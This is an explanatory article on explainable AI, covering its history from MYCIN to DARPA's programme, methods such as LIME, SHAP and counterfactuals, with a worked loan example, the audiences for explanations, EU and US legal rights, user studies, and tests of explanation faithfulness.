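# Explainable AI for human-AI teams: what explanations are for and how they are evaluated

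## Explanations, advice and the human-AI team

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give people usable reasons for an AI system's outputs. An explanation is information that a person receives about why a system produced a particular output, or about how the system works in general. People need explanations because many of the most accurate systems are hard to interpret. Researchers call a neural network a black box because the millions of numerical settings it derives from data include no list of reasons that an engineer could look up.

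Much of this research concerns AI-advised decisions, in which an AI system makes a recommendation and a person has the final say. For example, a loan officer sees a model's recommendation to refuse an application, then decides whether to refuse or grant it. The recommendation often comes with a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. An image classifier that returns "cat" with a score of 0.93 estimates a 93% probability that the picture shows a cat. The score does not explain the recommendation, and it may be wrong. Checking it requires comparing the classifier's outputs with the true labels to see whether about 93 in 100 pictures labelled "cat" with that score are in fact cats.

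A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work towards a common goal. In decision support, this usually means one person and one predictive model, according to Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of experiments, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) use a more demanding idea of a team from research on coordination, in which every member, human or machine, must behave predictably, accept direction, signal its status and intentions, and take in the others' signals. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a machine can be a team player only if people can observe and understand it, and explanation is one way to meet that condition.

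Haag notes that AI already matches or surpasses human experts in accuracy on many tasks, but there are still reasons to keep a person in the decision. People remain responsible even where a machine does most of the work. A physician, for example, is morally and legally responsible for a treatment even if an AI suggested it. AI also makes mistakes. Algorithms that search large data sets for suspicious activity often raise false alarms, and they can become less accurate as conditions diverge from their training data. A person may also know something that the model was never given. Designers therefore hope for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To achieve this, the person must be able to tell good advice from bad, and a recommendation alone gives them little basis for doing so.

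### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

The idea that AI should explain its advice predates black-box models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules supplied by experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the developers recall that Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display, in the programming language LISP, whichever rule the program was working on. The group then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. By 1975 the command had become WHY, and the program also had a second command, HOW.

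*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN responds with the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established the organism's gram stain, its rod shape and its ability to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, a forerunner of today's confidence scores. A second WHY brings up the larger goal that the rule serves, while HOW shows the evidence. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the gram stain, it replies "You said so".

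Physicians valued a system's ability to explain its decisions, at least in principle. The developers surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of 15 desirable abilities in which explaining decisions came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

In 1981 Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that restating a program's steps in English describes what the program did but cannot show why the steps are reasonable. The programmer needed that knowledge to write the code, but the code does not contain it. For example, one MYCIN rule linked an infection in someone who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley to a possible fungal cause. The rule is sound because a fungus in the valley's soil causes disease, but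 MYCIN did not store that reason and could only repeat the rule. Systems of the 1980s tried to improve on this by storing such background knowledge, modelling what the user already knew and answering questions about rejected alternatives. Then expert systems fell out of favour, and from the early 1990s to the early 2010s the subject went through what Mueller and colleagues call an "Explainability Winter". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a paper from this period, published by van Lent and colleagues in 2004.

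Machine learning brought the problem back in a harder form, because there were no longer hand-written rules to translate. In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited research proposals. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) aimed to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and must decide which to pursue. The agency's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified a user who knows the problem domain but is not an expert in machine learning, and added that systems would need to convey their uncertainty.

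The research started in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the agency's definition of explainable AI, under which users should learn the reason for an output, the system's strengths and weaknesses, and something of how it will behave in future. DARPA proposed three strategies for achieving this: altering neural networks so that they learn features people can interpret, building models with a readable structure, and probing a finished black-box model to infer a simpler approximation of it.

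The programme ended in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*), and assessments of it vary. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, one of its eleven teams, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and are slow to give them up. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves and where it fails. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that a growing number of critics think the difficulties have outweighed the achievements. It also credits the programme with funding LIME, the best-known technique for probing a black box, but this looks mistaken because DARPA's 2016 call already cites LIME as existing work.

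### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of one application. A global explanation describes the general logic behind all of a model's outputs. Someone who must act on a single recommendation tends to want a local explanation, while someone deciding whether to adopt the system has more use for a global one.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are readable by design. A short decision tree, or a formula that adds up a few weighted quantities, can serve as its own explanation. Other models need a separate procedure to produce an explanation after training, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods are the least explainable, but Gunning and Aha describe their graph of this trade-off as notional, and on some problems a readable model is just as accurate. The faithfulness of a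 post-hoc explanation, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computed, is always in question.

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a photograph, the scores are typically shown as a heat map over the pixels, and for a table of data, they are a list of positive and negative numbers.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) treats the model as a black box. It generates many slightly altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation consists of the simple model's own weights, which describe the black box only near that case, much as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a curve.

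SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. Start with none of the input's features known, so that the best available guess is the model's average output. Reveal the features one at a time and note how far each moves the guess. Because the movement can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For feature i among n features, the share is

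φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The shares always add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. With many features there are too many sets to work through, so in practice software often approximates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

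A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Haag sorts explanations by the question a user might ask a model. In this scheme, attribution answers "Why?" and a counterfactual answers "How to?", meaning how to get a different result. Examples answer "What else?" The system shows similar earlier cases and their outcomes, and the person compares them with the present one.

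Rules give the conditions under which an output follows. MYCIN explained its outputs with rules because the program itself ran on rules. For a black box, the anchors method searches for a condition that is enough to keep the output the same even when other features vary. An anchor is therefore roughly the reverse of a counterfactual.

Some explanations give reasons in sentences. MYCIN produced these by translating the rules it had used. DARPA also considered training a second neural network to write explanations for the first without identifying the features the first relied on. Text written this way can read well but have little to do with how the first network computed its output.

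### One loan application

In an invented example, a bank's model estimates the probability that an application deserves approval and recommends approval when that probability is above 0.5. Its inputs are income, job tenure and debt ratio, the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of refusal. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5. The advantage of this scale is that the inputs' contributions can be added together.

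An applicant with average values on all three inputs starts from log-odds of 0.5, a probability of about 0.62. The applicant in question has a debt ratio of 0.50, against an average of 0.30. The model's weight for debt ratio is −3, so the contribution is −3 × (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.6. The full attribution looks like this:

| Component | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.5 |
| Income | −0.4 |
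| Debt ratio | −0.6 |
| Job tenure | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **−0.3** |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 0.43, and the model recommends refusal. Its confidence score for refusal is 0.57, so the decision is close.

This model is readable by design, since anyone with the weights can redo the sum. The weight of −3 is part of a global explanation because it applies to every applicant. The contribution of −0.6 is local because it depends on this applicant's debt ratio, and it would be zero for someone with an average ratio. SHAP, applied to the log-odds, would give the same contributions as the table. It averages each feature's effect over the six orders in which three features can be revealed, and in a purely additive model the debt ratio changes the total by −0.6 in every order. If the model instead penalised debt more heavily at low incomes, the effect would vary with the order, and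 SHAP would still report the average. LIME, applied to the probability, would estimate the slope near this applicant, where each extra percentage point of debt ratio lowers the probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

The shares also depend on the average used for comparison. Suppose the bank measured debt ratio against an average of 0.45, perhaps because it drew its reference group from more indebted customers. Debt's contribution would shrink to −0.15 and the baseline would fall to 0.05. The total would still be −0.3, but income would now look like the main reason for refusal.

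The counterfactual holds income and tenure fixed. Without the debt contribution, the sum is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, so debt must subtract less than 0.3 for the probability to pass 0.5 and the recommendation to change to approval. This happens when the debt ratio is less than 0.10 above the average, which means below 0.40. On a monthly income of 3,000 dollars, debt payments would have to fall from 1,500 dollars to under 1,200. This is one of several counterfactuals. A sufficiently higher income would also change the recommendation, and whoever designs the explanation decides which change to show.

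The loan officer now has a score, a table and a threshold. All are arithmetically correct, but they describe the model and do not establish whether this applicant would repay. If the officer knows that the applicant's large car loan ends next month, the table points her to the figure that will soon be out of date, which gives her grounds to overrule the advice. If she does not know this, the table may make the refusal look well founded whether or not it is right. Gunning and Aha argued that an explanation should be judged by how much it helps its users, and proposed measuring users' satisfaction, their mental model, their performance on the task and whether their trust is appropriate. These measures may not agree. The officer could like the table and predict the model's next recommendation perfectly, yet make no better lending decisions than before.

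## Who an explanation is for and what it should achieve

The loan officer is only one of several people who might want that refusal explained. The engineers who built the model, the applicant, and an official who checks whether the bank lends fairly would each have questions, and an answer that suits one may be useless to the others. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) therefore argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that nobody can call a system interpretable without saying who is to interpret it.

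### Four audiences

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make the decision. Decision-subjects are the people the decision affects, data-subjects are those whose records trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles. The loan officer in the earlier example enters the application and can overrule the model, so she is both operator and executor. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) summarises a scheme by Langer and colleagues (2021) that names five groups: users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use).

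Four audiences cover most of what these lists separate.

| Audience | Question | What the answer should permit | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Why does the model produce this output, and is it a fault? | Repairing the data or the model, or restricting its use | The explanation misrepresents the model, and the engineers miss the fault or repair the wrong part |
| People who decide with the AI's advice | Is the recommendation right in this case? | Accepting good advice and overruling bad advice | The person follows wrong advice more readily, or rejects advice that was right |
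| People affected by the decision | Why did I get this result, was it fair, and what would change it? | Correcting an error, challenging the decision or getting a better result next time | The person can do nothing with the answer, or wastes effort on it |
| Auditors and regulators | Does the system treat people lawfully across many cases? | Approving it, ordering changes or imposing a penalty | Well-explained single cases hide an unlawful pattern |

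The attribution table from the loan example is more useful to some of these audiences than to others. A developer can see that a high debt ratio lowers the estimate, as it should, but cannot tell from one application whether the model makes errors for a whole class of customers. The officer can compare the debt figure with what she knows about the car loan. The applicant learns that her debt ratio contributed −0.6 to the log-odds, which doesn't tell her what to do. The counterfactual is more useful to her because it shows that monthly debt payments below 1,200 dollars would have changed the recommendation. Neither explanation is much use to an auditor, who needs the outcomes of thousands of applications, broken down by legally protected group.

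The audiences' aims can also conflict. An applicant who knows the threshold might move a debt into a relative's name for a month. The model would then recommend approval, though she would be no more likely to repay. Tomsett and colleagues point out that lenders may fear this kind of gaming if the system is too easy for applicants to understand.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticizes role lists for treating roles as fixed and for not separating what people know from what they need. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as an engineer but lack the engineer's training. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed practitioners and found that the tasks of a model's builders, "breakers" and consumers changed between planning, building and deployment. A person can also be both a user of a system and affected by it. Laato, Tiainen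 and colleagues (2022), in *How to explain AI systems to end users*, give the example of someone browsing Netflix, who both uses a recommendation system and is influenced by it. Designers are therefore safer relying on the question a person needs answered than on the person's job title.

### How people explain things to one another

Miller surveyed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect of explanations in ordinary life. Much later work on explainable AI starts from the four main findings he reports in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

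The first finding is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, called the foil, is what the person expected. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and co-authors, notes that this makes the explainer's job easier, because the explainer only has to find the difference between the two cases, not trace every cause of the event.

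The right answer depends on the foil. Suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour with the same debt ratio and job tenure but an average income. The neighbour's log-odds are 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and the model recommends approval. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her neighbour, the answer is income. A system that always reports the largest negative contribution in her table would cite debt, which doesn't answer her question because her neighbour has the same debt ratio.

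People also select a few causes out of many when they explain something. A house fire needs oxygen and timber, but an investigator names the faulty wire. Miller stresses that this selection is biased towards causes that seem unusual or relevant. Short explanations are therefore natural, but they give power to whoever chooses the causes. The bank in the example could present either income or debt as the main reason by changing the comparison group.

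Explanation is also social. The explainer fits the answer to what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask again. Drawing on the same research, Mueller and colleagues warn against explaining what a person already understands, because the person may conclude that they had misunderstood it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) infers that explainable systems should be interactive so that users can ask follow-up questions, which most attribution charts do not allow.

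Lastly, people care more about causes than probabilities. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment on explaining why some museum visitors make donations. One explanation was that visitors to the portrait gallery were more likely to donate, and the other was that seeing faces is known to stimulate generous feelings. People preferred the second because it gave a mechanism. This preference can mislead readers of AI explanations. The −0.6 in the loan table is a cause of the model's output, but a reader may easily mistake it for a cause of people failing to repay.

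Miller's account describes how people explain things to each other. It does not show that explanations built the same way lead to better decisions, and Miller expected that his findings would not suit every application. User studies have since found that people do not always prefer contrastive explanations, and that they like them more after a refusal than after an approval.

### What makes an explanation good

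Mueller and colleagues centre their literature review for DARPA's programme on this question. They argue that whether a text or chart is a good explanation depends on the material, the situation, and the person's prior knowledge and goal. A table of weights that enlightens an engineer may be meaningless to a customer.

They list features that good explanations tend to have. A good explanation is internally consistent and plausible, does not contradict the best available account of the system, and is clear, useful and suitably detailed. It also shows how the system works and when it stops working well. The list also includes completeness, which conflicts with suitable detail. A complete explanation would have to answer all ten of the questions that Mueller and colleagues found prompt people to seek one, from "How do I use it?" to "Why didn't it do z?", but an officer with a queue of applications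 needs only one or two of them answered.

A serious objection to judging explanations by whether people like them is that a person can be satisfied but uninformed. Mueller and colleagues accept that users may prefer an explanation that is clear but incomplete, or even a misleading one that helps them avoid mistakes. They also cite Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings. Someone who has just read a neat explanation of a model may likewise overestimate how well they understand the model until they try to explain it themselves.

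Similarly, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), quoted in the review, found that telling people why an automated aid might err increased their trust in it and reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted. Explanations can also have effects that ratings don't show. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) gave people biased recommendations in a simulated hiring task. Adding counterfactual explanations changed how participants took up the bias, but the trust they reported did not differ.

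The older evidence can hardly settle how well people tell good explanations from bad, because none of the evaluations that Mueller and colleagues reviewed had a control group that received plainly deficient explanations. Laato and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of end users and found that explanations had five goals (understandability, trustworthiness, transparency, controllability and fairness), none of which was better decisions. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people will ignore an explanation they find unreadable, but it is a poor substitute for checking what they learned or what they can now do.

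### Contesting a decision and changing it

A person affected by a decision can use an explanation to challenge it (contestability) or to obtain a different decision by changing something within their power (recourse). An explanation that supports one of these uses may undermine the other.

Suppose the bank's figure of 1,500 dollars for the applicant's monthly debt payments includes 350 dollars for a loan she has already repaid. Her true payments are 1,150 dollars, so her debt ratio is about 0.38 and the model would have recommended approval. The counterfactual offers recourse by giving her a target of monthly payments below 1,200 dollars, but she already meets it. Unless she also sees the inputs the bank used, she can't contest the decision and may spend months reducing her debts for no reason.

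*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) prioritizes contestability, proposing that explanations are valuable to affected people to the extent that they provide evidence that a past decision was unfair. On this view, the applicant needs more than a way to get approved. She might also need to know whether the recommendation would have been different if only her ethnic group had been different. Even if the recommendation would have been the same, the decision could still be unfair, because other inputs can act as proxies for group membership. Job tenure, for example, may be shorter for people who took time off to raise children.

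Recourse can become outdated because a counterfactual describes the model on the day of the decision. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant has reduced her debts, the threshold may have changed.

### Legal rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

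Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to learn that automated decision-making exists, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about its significance and expected consequences. The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. Lawyers therefore disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

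The EU Court of Justice clarified what explanation people are owed for an automated decision in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data about them would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two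 sides' interests.

The word "solely" limits all this for AI-advised decisions, because Article 22 does not apply if the loan officer really decides. The court narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In that case one company calculated the score and another used it, so the ruling does not directly settle whether Article 22 applies when a bank's staff routinely approve the output of the bank's own model.

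Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that others make about them with an AI's advice. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, but not when the system is for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it.

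Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and appears to keep its original date. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so a refused applicant may be unable to rely on Article 86 in practice until December 2027.

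In the United States, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether or not an algorithm was involved. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough, but lenders do not have to include advice on how to qualify.

### Acceptance among delivery riders

Companies that manage workers by algorithm often want an explanation to get the worker to accept the decision. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, tested whether explanations have this effect on 1,107 gig riders for a large food delivery platform in China. According to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, the scenario was a fine that an AI system had imposed for a late delivery.

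The researchers varied the explanation in two ways. A factual version gave the reason for the fine, for example that the delivery was three minutes late. A counterfactual version added that the rider could have avoided the fine by taking only orders they could finish on time. Explanations were also either local, with details of the specific delivery such as a delay of 3 minutes 15 seconds, or global, with the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

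Acceptance was higher with counterfactual explanations than with factual ones, and higher with local explanations than with global ones. Riders who accepted the decision also reported better relations with management. But combining local and counterfactual explanations reduced these gains. Yang and colleagues attribute this to cognitive load, meaning the rider had too much to process at once. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario produced the same pattern.

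Accounts differ on how bad the combination was. Dong-A Ilbo wrote that riders who received both felt aversion to the AI's decision, and Macquarie University's *TMI AI* reported that acceptance drops. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, which is compatible with either a reduced gain or an outright drop in acceptance. Suppose, with invented figures, that acceptance on a seven-point scale averaged 4.0 for a factual, global explanation and 4.6 with either improvement alone. If the gains added up, the combination would score 5.2. A score of 4.7 would be a reduced gain, though no lower than with one improvement, while a score of 3.8 would mean that acceptance was lower than with neither.

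The researchers' practical advice also goes beyond the comparison they tested. *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, their Journal of Management Studies summary for managers, contrasts a message full of jargon about "latency" and "the optimal algorithm" with a short one that advises a rider called Alex to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The short message has elements of both a local and a counterfactual explanation, because it is addressed to one rider and names a change that would improve his rating. The jargon-filled message contains no counterfactual. The example therefore supports brevity more than it supports keeping the two types of explanation separate.

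Acceptance is also the platform's goal more than the rider's. Participants responded to a scenario, and the experiment measured how willing they were to accept the fine. If a delivery was late because the restaurant was slow, an explanation that helped the rider get the fine cancelled would serve the rider better, but it could count as a failure on this measure.

### Fairness in a parole experiment

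Two parole boards can be equally accurate overall even if one makes far more mistakes about Black prisoners than about white ones. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving people information about an AI's bias changes how their errors are distributed across groups.

The researchers recruited 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole. The profiles came from Florida court records, and participants saw each candidate's personal details, criminal history and current charge. The records also showed whether the person had gone on to reoffend, which the researchers hid from participants and used to judge whether each decision was correct. They copied each criminal history across men and women and across Black and white candidates, so that neither sex nor ethnicity predicted reoffending. Every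 participant made decisions under three conditions: unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was overall, which ethnic group it was biased against, and how much each input contributed to the bias.

| | Unaided | AI advice | AI advice and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
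| Average accuracy gap between ethnic groups (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average accuracy gap between sexes (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap to expect from chance alone (points) | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the gaps between groups shrank by more than half from the first condition to the third. Measuring only accuracy would have shown almost no benefit from the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that it made decisions fairer but reduced usability.

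The number of decisions casts doubt on this conclusion. The researchers measured each participant's gap as an absolute difference, so chance gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out. With eight decisions, a participant judges only four people from each group, and one extra mistake creates a gap of 25 percentage points. The chance row in the table assumes that every participant is right 60% of the time about both groups and has no bias. The gaps it predicts shrink about as much as the reported ones. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the chance calculation is hard to reconcile with that finding.

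They also report that the proportion of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. This too may partly reflect the number of decisions. Half the candidates in each condition had reoffended, so an accuracy of 60% implies that, across all participants, most denials were correct even without help. The average was probably only 45% because some participants denied parole rarely or never, and such participants are more common when there are only eight decisions.

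The AI in the study was simulated to be right half the time, and the charts were randomly generated, so participants had no real bias to correct. They identified the amount of bias on the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%). A stronger test would use the same number of decisions in every condition and a model with a real, known bias, so that researchers could see whether people overruled its unfair recommendations.

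## Explanations for developers: faithfulness and finding faults

Developers use explanations to find out what a model is doing so that they can repair it. An explanation must therefore be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computed, before its clarity is of any use to them. The random charts in the parole experiment described no real model, yet participants could still read them and act on them. A developer who worked from such a chart would look for nonexistent faults or miss real ones.

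### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example, which resembles the second network that DARPA considered, is a component that learns to imitate people's written reasons. It produces plausible text with no guarantee of faithfulness. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

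A faithful explanation that looks wrong is useful to a developer because it can expose a fault in the model. For example, a faithful heat map might show that a model identified a wolf from the snow behind it. Designers who adjust explanations until users find them sensible risk removing this evidence. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

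Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

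Nobody can observe a neural network's reasoning directly, so researchers test for consequences a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently. All three can be false, and tests built on them are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it. Every explanation also simplifies, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, rather than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

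Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

### Deleting the inputs ranked most important

If a feature attribution is faithful, removing the highest-scoring inputs should change the output more than removing the others. To test this, a developer replaces the highest-scoring inputs with something uninformative, such as grey pixels or an average value, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes.

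In the earlier loan example, the model put the probability of approval at 0.426. The table shows what happens when the developer sets one input at a time to its average.

| Input replaced | Attribution (log-odds) | New probability of approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.6 | 0.574 | +0.149 |
| Income | −0.4 | 0.525 | +0.099 |
| Job tenure | +0.2 | 0.378 | −0.048 |

The sizes of the changes follow the same order as the attributions, so the explanation passes. An explanation that listed job tenure as the main reason would fail. Researchers also run the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked input. With income and tenure set to their averages and the debt ratio unchanged, the probability of refusal is 0.525, compared with 0.574 for the full application, so the debt ratio alone is enough to produce a refusal.

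The test result depends on the replacement value, just as the attribution depends on the average used for comparison. With the alternative average of 0.45 for the debt ratio, income would rank first in both. The test can therefore confirm that an explanation fits a comparison group, but not that the bank chose the right group.

Deletion also misses important inputs when either of two is enough to produce the same result. Suppose a different model refuses anyone who has either a high debt ratio or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. Deleting only one doesn't change the decision, so both look unimportant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, reports this problem in a rival method that removed one word at a time. That method did badly on decision trees because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

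Images raise a further difficulty because a photograph with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may change because the patch is unfamiliar, not because the pixels under it mattered. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that the exact effect of such artefacts on test scores is unclear. To address this problem, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new model on the altered images. Because the new model has been trained on images with grey patches, a fall in its accuracy is better evidence that the missing pixels carried information.

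But the developer wants to debug the original model, not the new one. Suppose the original model uses a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. With the tag removed, the new model might learn to use the bones instead and do just as well. The test would then suggest that the tag was unimportant, although the original model depended on it. As *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out, ROAR measures which inputs matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones mattered to a specific prediction.

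Some of these problems disappear if the researcher already knows the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers that used at most ten words of any product review, and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for LIME on simple models, which least need a separate explanation.

### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a test for saliency maps, which are explanations in the form of heat maps over an image's pixels. The test scrambles a network's weights, the numerical settings it acquires in training. If the map stays the same, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

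They first computed a map for a trained network. Then they replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and computed the map again. They repeated this one layer at a time towards the input until none of the learned weights were left. At each stage they compared the new map with the original by eye and with statistics such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

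In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without any training. An outline of a bird is a plausible explanation for the label "bird" regardless of what the network has learned.

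The statistics also showed a change that was missed by eye. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, still showed the shape of the bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers. But the pixels' positive and negative signs were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation that took account of sign fell to zero.

Passing the test shows only that a method's explanations depend on the model's weights. The explanations could still highlight the wrong pixels. For example, a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator and coloured pixels based on its output would always pass.

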